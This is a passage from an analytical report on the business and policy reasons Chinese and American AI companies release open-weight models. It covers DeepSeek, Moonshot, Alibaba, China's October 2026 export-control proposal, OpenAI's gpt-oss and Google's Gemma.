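On these facts, DeepSeek's releases pass the "no economic sense" test, because they would benefit the company even if OpenAI lost nothing. DeepSeek gains loyal staff and many users by publishing its weights, and Liang thinks it loses few sales. But DeepSeek also fits the pattern of rent denial best of the three companies, because it publishes the same models that it runs on its own service and lets anyone host them. Its conduct is consistent with both motives, so Liang's statements about his rivals matter more here than such statements would for Moonshot or Alibaba.

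### What Liang has said about rivals' profits

Liang told the investors that price cuts were bad for DeepSeek's competitors, who were certainly not cheering, because a company that halves its price loses half its revenue. He was describing how unusual his own employees were for celebrating a price cut, and he did not call his rivals' losses a benefit.

In Wu's translation, Liang says that OpenAI had expected to monopolise the world but would face challengers, possibly including Chinese companies "willing to take less", and that companies that want to take more will lose to those that want to take less. In another answer, translated by the Asian technology newsletter The Low Down, he says he "absolutely" doesn't believe that model developers can keep most of the industry's profit. He expects costs and timing to be the only lasting differences between them, which would leave nobody with a windfall.

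Liang's remarks are mostly predictions. He thinks high margins would disappear whatever DeepSeek did, because there are too many capable developers. Someone who believes that has little reason to spend money trying to reduce his rivals' profits. Still, he does seem pleased at the prospect, and he admits that DeepSeek has harmed many people's interests. He could also have been choosing his words for the investors in his audience, who included Tencent, a competitor in AI.

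Liang also said he didn't want to be any internet company's rival and was willing to help competitors, naming Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. All three are Chinese, so the offer is weak evidence of how he feels towards OpenAI. However, the MIT licence lets American laboratories study and use DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek has shown them in its papers how to run their own models more cheaply. A company intent on reducing OpenAI's profits would have had good reason to keep those methods secret.

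Outsiders have made the case for rent denial more directly than anyone at DeepSeek has. HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI* relays a Bloomberg report that cheap, open Chinese models could damage the business prospects of OpenAI and Anthropic. A standard task cost 2 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A price difference that large could well take customers from Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek intended that.

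Liang's commitment to openness may also have weakened a little. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek would not close its models. By 2026 he was telling investors only that the best ones would probably stay open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

### Why a shortage of chips can favour openness

The shortage of computing power gives Chinese developers a more ordinary reason to publish weights. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. In the leaked transcript, he expects to be short of capacity in 2026 and possibly for two more years. Moonshot reportedly stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because its servers were full.

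Suppose customers want 250 trillion tokens a month from a developer whose servers can produce only 100 trillion. The developer earns $2 per million tokens, or $200 million a month. If it keeps its model closed, it has to turn away customers, many of whom will build their products around a competitor's model. If it lets other companies host the model, they can serve the remaining 150 trillion tokens while the developer still fills its own servers. The developer loses no revenue as long as its price holds, and charging the hosts 30 cents per million tokens would bring in another $45 million a month.

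But the hosts might push the price down. A fall of 50 cents would cost the developer $50 million a month on its own sales, more than it would receive in fees. The developer could also have kept the model closed and charged more. If adding $1 to the price reduced demand to the 100 trillion tokens that it could serve, it would earn $300 million a month. So a developer that is short of chips doesn't necessarily make the most money by sharing its model. For sharing to make sense, it must also want to keep customers until it can serve them itself.

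This explanation fits DeepSeek only in part. Ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) says that DeepSeek first set a high price for V4 because it feared too much demand, and later cut that price to a quarter. It would not have needed the high price if it had been counting on other hosts to take the extra customers. And if the later price left those hosts no profit, they would not have taken many customers.

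### Moonshot's paid hosting

A shortage of chips explains Moonshot's choices better. Kimi K3 is so large that most customers will rent it from a host, and all but the smallest hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The company can therefore earn money from customers it lacks the chips to serve.

The terms may also have kept K3's price from falling far, since several hosts charge exactly what Moonshot does. Moonshot seems to have avoided the problem in the example above, where the developer could lose more from price competition than it gained in fees.

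Moonshot's reason for publishing the weights at all is less obvious. It could have licensed K3 privately to a few large cloud companies, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, and still collected fees on the demand it couldn't meet. Publishing the weights must have offered something more, such as free advertising and help from outside programmers.

DeepSeek and Moonshot may have released their weights partly to win over foreign customers who distrust Chinese suppliers, though this explanation comes from outsiders. A bank in London might refuse to send its data to Moonshot's servers but be willing to use K3 through Amazon. A private licence to Amazon would have solved that problem too, but only customers who hold the weights can be sure of keeping the model if a government cuts off its supplier. Wu mentions the worries about data and about being cut off in a note commenting on DeepSeek's openness,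 but Liang mentions neither when explaining why DeepSeek publishes its weights.

This reason is weaker for DeepSeek than for Moonshot. When a foreign company runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines or rents it from Amazon, DeepSeek receives nothing. ChinaTalk concludes that the business customers who supply most of DeepSeek's revenue must be paying to use DeepSeek's own service.

Moonshot does not seem to be trying to reduce the leaders' profits. K3 was strong enough to cut into them, since by Raschka's count it was only 95 days behind the best closed models at its release. A company with that aim would have let every host compete to sell K3 as cheaply as possible. Moonshot had come close to doing so a year earlier with Kimi K2's looser licence, but it tightened its terms once it had a model that customers would pay more for. It was still short of chips, which may explain why it wanted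 other companies to host K3, but the new terms suggest that it also wanted the revenue. Moonshot's founders are not known to have described losses at OpenAI or Anthropic as a benefit.

### Alibaba's open models and closed flagships

Unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, Alibaba has a cloud business that gives it a reason to publish its models. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need rented computers once their products are in regular use. By January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times and made 113,000 variations on them. If a small share of those developers became cloud customers, Alibaba could recover the cost of the free models without taking any business from OpenAI.

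A March 2026 report from an American congressional commission, which Jordamøn cites, describes open models as a way to lock developers into Chinese cloud services. That probably overstates Alibaba's hold on developers, because the licence for most of its open models lets them run the models just as easily on Amazon's computers.

This helps to explain why Alibaba treats small and large models differently. Someone who downloads a small Qwen model to a laptop may later need a bigger machine and rent it from Alibaba. Almost no one can run a model with trillions of parameters at home, so most users will rent access to it from the start. If Alibaba published the weights under a permissive licence, rival cloud companies could serve those users instead.

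Alibaba first kept a major model closed in September 2025. According to InfoCity's *Alibaba выпустила предварительную версию ИИ-модели Qwen3-Max с 1 трлн. параметров* (2025), people could chat with Qwen3-Max-Preview on the Qwen Chat website, but developers had to pay Alibaba or one of its partners to use it in their own software. For short requests, Alibaba charged about 86 cents per million input tokens and $3.44 per million output tokens. In Alibaba's own tests, the model beat Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, then two of the best free models. Around the start of April 2026, Alibaba launched three more closed models within three days and said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

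Alibaba has gone back and forth on openness since then. Later in 2026 it published the full 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max, though with limits on commercial use. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without weights. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba promised smaller open versions soon. The company also claimed that Qwen4-Max beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the best open-weight model, on coding tests.

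### Why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max

Revenue is the explanation with the longest record. Jordamøn notes that Alibaba wants its cloud business to reach $100 billion in revenue within five years, which would require annual growth of more than 40%. Both Qwen3-Max-Preview and Qwen4-Max beat the best free models in Alibaba's own tests, so customers had a reason to pay for them. Habibi's model predicts that a company will withhold an AI model's weights in this situation.

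A second possibility is that Alibaba was worried about hackers, who can run an open-weight model privately and change how it behaves. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all weakened the offensive hacking abilities of their recent models. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and still published the weights on 4 November. Alibaba had reduced the same risk in Qwen4-Max, so it could have published those weights too. It may have been more worried than Moonshot about the remaining danger, which no known method removes completely. But fear of hacking can hardly explain why Alibaba also kept image and video models closed, as it had been doing before April 2026.

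The third explanation is a Chinese government proposal from October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft might also restrict the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading", which is practically how Alibaba had described Qwen4-Max. A company can stop serving foreign customers if the law changes, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so it would have been sensible to wait for the final rules.

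The export proposal explains the change between Qwen 3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max better than revenue, because Alibaba wanted cloud revenue throughout the year. But Alibaba began closing its flagships 13 months before the proposal, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro after it. Ding and Anderson quote no reason from Alibaba. Revenue probably explains the general pattern since 2025, while the proposal may have settled the decision in November.

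None of this looks like an attempt to deny rivals monopoly profits. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private even though, by its own account, the model was better at programming than one of Anthropic's best models. Publishing it could have hurt American profits far more than any earlier Qwen release. Alibaba may still have liked the idea of weakening its American rivals, but not enough to give up sales of the model.

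All three explanations are consistent with Alibaba publishing the smaller Qwen4 models, so their release wouldn't show which one is right. What Alibaba does with the flagship after China settles its export rules should be more informative. If the rules allow publication and Alibaba still withholds the weights, the most likely reason will be revenue. If it publishes them promptly under a permissive licence, it was probably waiting for the government.

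## Does the Chinese state use open models against American firms?

Official documents leave little doubt that the Chinese government favours open models. There is much less evidence that it orders companies to release them, and hardly any that it is trying to reduce American companies' profits.

### What official policy asks for

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions in August 2025 to speed up the use of AI in almost every industry by 2035. According to the newswire GMT8 Press (2025), the council promised to support communities where developers share models, tools and data, and to reward contributors. It also encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source work.

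The council's targets concern the use of AI in China. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that the council wants adoption of products such as AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Free models should help meet these targets. A companion plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

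The council also called for international cooperation on open-source AI, shared data and computing, and joint governance under the United Nations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. Li Yang, writing in the state newspaper China Daily, stresses the council's promotion of AI as an "international public good".

That phrase could be used to justify undercutting American companies, since nobody earns monopoly profits on something that everyone shares. But it also has a diplomatic use, because governments whose hospitals and schools run on Chinese models have a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* treats open models as a source of such influence for both countries, and notes that the American government's AI plan also calls for them. Official support for open models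 is therefore poor evidence of hostility to American companies.

A government that wanted to hurt foreign companies probably wouldn't say so publicly, so the absence of this aim from official documents doesn't prove much. Still, faster adoption at home and more influence abroad are enough to explain the policy.

### The congressional commission's two loops

The fullest American account of the policy is *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong argues that open models help China through two cycles. In the first, low prices and free weights attract users, whose work helps developers improve the models, which then attract more users. In the second, Chinese factories, warehouses and robots that run on AI produce data about physical work, which companies can use to train better models.

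Luong warns that American limits on advanced chips may do little to stop the industrial cycle. Open models reduce the computing power a factory needs, so China can keep collecting this data without the best hardware. A Reuters report on the paper, carried by The News as *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, quotes the paper's conclusion that openness lets China "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

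Neither cycle depends on American companies losing money. Even if someone refunded those companies' losses, Chinese developers would still get feedback from users, and Chinese factories would still produce data. Luong may well be right that open models threaten America's lead in AI. That would make them a successful industrial policy, but it wouldn't show that Beijing was practising rent denial.

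Luong also writes that "China has opted to go all in" on open-source AI, which blurs the difference between the government and the companies. The finding that follows is about companies, most of which publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. "All in" had become too strong even for the companies by November, when Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max.

### Who decides to release a model?

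DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba release their models on quite different terms, each suited to the company's own business. If officials were directing the releases, the terms would probably be similar.

The Chinese government could afford to pay for open models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research institute, puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million. If the state wanted to weaken American companies, paying that would be a cheap way to stop Chinese developers from waiting for one another to release an open model. But DeepSeek's best-known funding is private, starting with Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, mentions a report that Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested $15 billion in October 2026.

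Subsidies, state investment or vouchers for cheap computing would show that the government wanted Chinese AI companies to succeed. They would be evidence that the government directs open releases only if companies had to publish their models' weights to get the support. For the support to be evidence of rent denial, officials would also have to choose which models to fund based on how much each would hurt American companies.

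Informal pressure is harder to rule out. Chinese AI companies need official approval for much of what they do, so they have good reason to follow the State Council's preferences without an order. However, in the best-documented case of officials overruling an AI company, the officials acted to keep technology under Chinese control. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that Chinese regulators reviewed the deal on security grounds and that the companies had to reverse it.

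### From encouragement to possible limits

In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models (carried by Business Standard as *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*). Two of the three anonymous sources said the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones, and two said the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed restricting who could invest in AI start-ups and treating the theft of AI technology as a national security crime.

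Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the ministry had asked companies about limiting foreign downloads of model weights. Regulators also wanted to stop Western companies from buying leading Chinese start-ups, according to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026).

Reuters could not immediately confirm the Financial Times report, but the October proposal confirmed much of both reports. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the 23. A company would need a licence to export a restricted technology.

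### What the October proposal covers

The proposal would require a licence for a large model's core technology if the model met any one of three conditions. This technology includes the weights, the source code and the methods that speed up training and inference.

The first condition is training that used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI's estimates, found that no released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.

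A model would also need a licence if it had at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models were that large, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). But size is an imperfect measure of ability. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that it matched the performance of models three or four times as large (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

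The remaining condition is "global leading" ability, which means a place in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk notes that the ministries do not name a body to do the ranking. It adds that models could be ranked on overall performance, skill at a particular task, safety, training efficiency or the number of user requests. A cheap and popular model could therefore need a licence even if many others were more capable.

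The proposal would also restrict exports based on training data, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Companies could not export a model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". They would need a licence to export a model of any size trained on "important data", a broader class of information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. The proposal makes exceptions when the company could lawfully get the data from public sources, or when such data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company met several other requirements.

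How a model reaches foreign users matters at least as much as its size. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), an account of the ministry's explanation from the state news agency, describes much lighter treatment for some routes than for others:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's online service, app or website | No export licence |
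| As weights that are already public | No export licence |
| As a new open release | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| As a private copy on someone else's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

So a developer might find it easier to release a new model publicly than to license it privately to one foreign cloud company. Once the weights were public, foreign hosts could use them without a Chinese export licence. This is the clearest sign that the government still favours open models, and it preserves the competition between hosts that pushes down the leaders' prices.

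Much depends on whether the automatic licences are automatic in practice. The ministry used a phrase that means roughly "export as soon as you file". Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this promise would mean, and that new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies (cited in Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). The American law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the ministry has not released all the details of these easier procedures.

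### Registration and the first clearances

The bans and licences were only proposals, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register with the ministry before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for foreign use or letting a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must state who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and for how much money. They must also register exports they had started but not finished by 16 October.

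ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. It is unclear whether a company that only uploads its weights has to register, since it has no buyer and no price. ChinaTalk points to a question on the form about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. Akin says it is unsettled which activities need registration.

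On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration and could now release models openly and license them abroad. Stan says that The Next Web had not verified the claim, and that neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters. Foreigners could already use both companies' models. The clearance was for handing over the technology itself, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.

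The clearance took less than a week, which suggests that officials weren't using registration to block open releases. But it doesn't show how they would treat a very large model, because none of DeepSeek's models had reached two trillion parameters. Moonshot provided better evidence when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the best open-weight model, 19 days after the announcement. If the government had been determined to keep China's strongest models within the country, it would surely have tried to stop this release.

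The proposal may even have hurried some releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules are final, because the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Alibaba evidently didn't act on this incentive, since it launched Qwen4-Max without weights that same month.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Soon afterwards, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, defended the plan and repeated the promise of automatic licences, but mentioned no final catalogue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls the plan a proposal. The law firm may have written the article earlier, since it describes the consultation as still open. Even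 so, the ministries had apparently not published a final version by early December, and exporters still had to register.

Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, could become the first real test of the final rules because it has roughly 3 trillion parameters, well above the threshold. It is behind schedule, which The Business Times's sources attribute to American companies' defences against distillation and new American limits on computing, not to the Chinese proposal.

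### How much does security explain?

The Ministry of Commerce said it wanted to keep dangerous technology from people who might attack infrastructure, defence companies or government systems. There are good reasons to take this seriously. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model could also use it to attack China's own networks.

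Officials had been worried about AI hacking for months. According to Business Standard, two of Reuters' sources said in July that they feared Washington would use Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software. Officials would have learned from that fear how valuable such abilities could be, though it doesn't by itself explain limits on exporting Chinese models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News' *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, said China would have to accept that some of its models would eventually become dangerous.

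Some Chinese companies were already being careful. In August, two months before the proposal, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

The outright bans fit the security explanation well. They cover tools that write malicious code and constantly alter it to avoid detection, and advanced AI agents for defence or critical infrastructure. The threshold of 10^26 operations also matches one that President Biden used in a 2023 order on AI safety and that California later adopted.

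Other parts of the proposal have little to do with hacking. A model could make the top ten because many people use it or because it was cheap to train, neither of which makes it dangerous. The same announcement also covers the design of advanced chips, the manufacture of solar cells and methods for gene therapy. And if security were the only concern, the ministry would be unlikely to promise automatic licences for open releases, which are the most useful to hackers.

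### Technology worth keeping

The rest of the proposal makes more sense as an attempt to protect valuable technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese analysts consider the revision necessary to prevent "the outflow of core technologies", now that China exports technology as well as importing it. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the government was targeting industries in which China has a growing edge.

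Chinese leaders may see protecting technology and protecting the country as the same aim. ChinaTalk cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said China had to protect intellectual property strictly to safeguard its core technologies and national security. That year, the government added algorithms to the export catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

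Beijing may also want something to bargain with. *MOFCOM's New Rules* (ChinaTalk, 2026) argues that Chinese regulators are looking for new leverage while other countries try to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Weights that anyone can download offer little leverage, because the government can't take them back. But foreign companies that had built products on Chinese models would want each new version, and a licensing system would let Beijing threaten to withhold it.

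If Beijing wanted to use open models to reduce American profits, it should have become keener on releasing them as Chinese models caught up, because a free model does more harm the closer it is to the leaders' models. Suppose, with made-up figures, that releasing a Chinese model a year behind would cost American companies $1 billion, and releasing one three months behind would cost them $6 billion. If officials valued each dollar of American losses at 10 cents to China, the benefit of a release would rise from $100 million to $600 million. They would then restrict the better model only if they expected its release to cost China more than $600 million through missed sales, exposed methods and security risks.

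Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign downloads of the country's models in the summer of 2026, when those models most threatened American companies' prices. Reuters noted that such limits could raise costs for businesses around the world, many of which would have had to go back to paying American companies. Officials probably would not have considered the limits if their main concern had been hurting those companies.

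The October proposal is weaker evidence on this point than the July talks because the ministry promised to let open releases continue, and a government that wanted to weaken American companies could still ask developers to file a form first. But the promise also fits the State Council's stated aims of wider adoption and more influence abroad. The ministry offered even easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization and more support to poorer countries, which makes sense for a government seeking friends and users. A government trying to deny American companies profits would have more reason to care about customers in the United States and Europe, where the leading American companies have more profit to lose.

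## Why do OpenAI and Google release open models too?

OpenAI and Google sell leading closed models, so both lose business to free ones. Yet Google has released open-weight models called Gemma since February 2024, and OpenAI released two, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. One possible reason is to limit the loss of customers who would leave for a free model anyway. If those customers choose the company's own free model and keep using its tools and formats, they may return to its paid models when they need something better.

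### Fighting brands

Companies facing cheap newcomers sometimes launch a cheap product too, which marketers call a fighting brand. It is hard to design one that keeps the customers who care most about price without drawing others away from the expensive original. Intel launched its Celeron processors in 1998 to counter low-cost chips from AMD. Reviewers found the first ones too slow, but a faster version later that year was good enough to compete with Intel's own Pentium II.

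Releasing a free model is riskier than selling a cheap chip like Intel's Celeron. Intel earned money on every Celeron, whereas a developer may earn nothing when another company hosts its free model. Intel could also have stopped making Celerons once they had served their purpose, but a developer can't recall weights it has published.

Suppose a leader has 100 customers for its cheapest paid model, each worth $10,000 a year in profit, and a rival's free model is about to take 40 of them. If the leader publishes a free model too, 30 of the 40 choose it instead, and 10 of those later buy the leader's larger model, at a profit of $12,000 each. The release brings in $120,000, but if more than 12 of the 60 customers who would have kept paying switch to the leader's free model, the leader loses money overall. Without the rival's free model, none of the 100 would have been leaving, and the release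 would mostly have reduced the leader's sales, which may be why OpenAI waited so long.

### What OpenAI gave away

At the end of January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

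OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 80.1% on a test of graduate-level science and 62.4% on a test of fixing real software bugs, and the smaller scored 71.5% and 60.7%.

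Both gpt-oss models were weaker than the best model OpenAI sold. OpenAI compared the larger one to o4-mini and the smaller one to o3-mini, the cheaper models in its paid reasoning line. *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open-weights models since GPT-2*, an outside summary, ranked them generally ahead of o3-mini but behind o4-mini and the full-size o3. Two days after releasing them, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept it closed.

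Other details of the release suggest a defensive purpose. The free models handle only text, and OpenAI directed developers who wanted images, built-in tools or easy integration to its paid service. It made gpt-oss compatible with that service's programming interface and gave away software for handling the models' prompt format. A developer who started with gpt-oss could therefore move to a paid OpenAI model without rewriting much code. This does little to keep customers, though, because shared formats make it just as easy to move from a paid model to a free one.

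Safety may also explain why OpenAI released a model weaker than its best. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model on biology and hacking data, as an attacker might, and found that it still fell below the company's threshold for "high" capability. OpenAI says this finding informed its decision to release. A stronger model might have failed the same test, and OpenAI would then have had to keep it closed regardless of the commercial reasons for releasing it.

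There is little sign of a successor to gpt-oss. OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes several closed models and no open-weight one. OpenAI has instead been using closed models to compete on price. GPT-6.1 Sol, launched on 29 September, costs a fifth as much as the flagship GPT-6 Astra. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* describes Sol as part of a price war with Anthropic. Sol is much closer to an ordinary fighting brand than gpt-oss was, because it brings in revenue and OpenAI can change its price or withdraw it.

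### Four generations of Gemma

Google has kept up its open releases for longer. The first Gemma models had two and seven billion parameters, and several publications saw them as a response to Meta's Llama, according to *Gemma (language model)*. Gemma 2 followed in June 2024, Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma 4 in April 2026. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* still described Gemma 4 as the newest and most capable version.

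Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own terms. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a switch to Apache 2.0, so that developers would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". OpenAI had already chosen that licence for gpt-oss, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* notes that the wave of Chinese open models used it too. By then, a restrictive licence probably made it harder to compete for developers.

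Gemma has stayed small. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, which take up about 62 gigabytes at full precision, so it fits on one data-centre chip. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best single-chip model trailed the overall leader by 23 points, so Gemma must trail the leader by at least that much. The leader may not have been one of Google's Gemini models, so the gap to Gemini may be somewhat smaller, but it is still far too large for Gemma to replace Gemini on difficult work.

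### Did users stay?

Both families are popular. Gemma had 150 million downloads in May 2025, according to *Google’s Gemma AI models surpass 150M downloads*, and 400 million when Gemma 4 came out. Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, announced that it had passed a billion in August. Gemma thus gained 600 million downloads in less than five months, after 400 million in its first 25 months. Its new licence and better models arrived together, so it is hard to tell which contributed more to the faster growth. The total excludes copies built into Android and Chrome, according to The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*.

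Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Hugging Face, the main source of open models, counts every request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies the model once and serves a million customers adds one. Companies' totals also differ from outside counts. Meta claimed 1.2 billion Llama downloads by April 2025, but Lambert and Brand, who track a selected set of models and filter out suspicious spikes, had counted only 476 million by March 2026.

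They therefore compare each model with others of similar size and age. Six months after its release, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class. By May 2026 the two gpt-oss models led their classes, with 37.8 million and 68.3 million downloads. OpenAI was also getting more downloads a month than Mistral got from all the models it had published.

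But users as a whole kept moving to Chinese models:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of open-model downloads | 52% (March 2025) | 35% (March 2026) | All file requests since November 2023 |
| Chinese share of open-model downloads | 29% (March 2025) | 56% (March 2026) | The same |
| Chinese share of new derivatives | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) | Adapted versions that developers upload |
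| Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter | 2.8% (late 2024) | 73% (January 2026) | Tokens handled by each month's ten most used open models |
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's share of OpenRouter | About 70% (2025) | About 30% (2026) | Work done by open and closed models together |

The first four rows come from Lambert and Brand, and the two download shares are calculated from their totals. Without OpenAI's roughly 79 million downloads by March 2026, the American share would fall only from 35% to 33%. Google did better on derivatives, with Gemma accounting for about a tenth of new ones, as did Llama. But in February 2026, developers based 69% of new derivatives on Alibaba's Qwen.

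The last row comes from a September 2026 report by Juniper Research. According to TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper*, the report's figures cover all traffic through OpenRouter. Most of what the three American companies sell there is closed, so the fall is better evidence that customers are leaving paid American models than that Gemma or gpt-oss is losing to Qwen. TechRadar nevertheless presents the report as showing that Chinese models are driving the three companies out of the "open market". Mozilla gives a better idea of how American open models were doing. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

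Scientific papers offer further evidence because they record which models researchers used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for reports of model use. Among papers that used a single model family, the share using OpenAI's closed GPT models fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in the first half of 2026. Only 0.7% used gpt-oss and 1.9% used Gemma, compared with 22% for Qwen. So gpt-oss can't have drawn many of these researchers away from OpenAI's paid models, but it also attracted few of those who were leaving anyway.

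After adjusting for differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. Of the latter, 18.5% used a non-Chinese open model. American open models may therefore remain competitive in the markets where OpenAI and Google earn most of their money, even as they lose share worldwide.

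### Policy, privacy and research

The US government had also begun to ask for open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration argued that open models could become global standards in business and academic research, and that the United States needed leading ones based on American values. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models. OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days later and described American open models as a way to expand "democratic AI rails". The plan can't have prompted the project, which must have taken months, but it made this a good time for OpenAI to announce the models.

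Releasing an open model also helps an American company argue for limits on Chinese ones, because it weakens the objection that American businesses would have no replacement. OpenAI signed the summer's open letter defending open models, but it was reportedly lobbying privately to restrict Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

Demand for models that run locally probably explains more of Google's behaviour than politics or defence. NASA and two companies run Gemma on satellites, where sending every image down to a data centre would use up scarce bandwidth. India's health authority uses it to put medical reports into standard formats in an app with more than 100 million downloads. Many such users can't or won't send their data to Gemini, so Google gives up few sales by serving them for free. Gemma is also partly a complement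 to Google's own products, since Android and Chrome become more useful with a small model built in. It would therefore be worth publishing even if no rival offered a free model.

OpenAI has no phone operating system or browser as widely used as Google's, so it gains less from local use. Its early partners for gpt-oss included organisations that wanted to keep data on their own machines or adapt a model to specialised data. But OpenAI cannot charge them for running the model, and they might never become paying customers.

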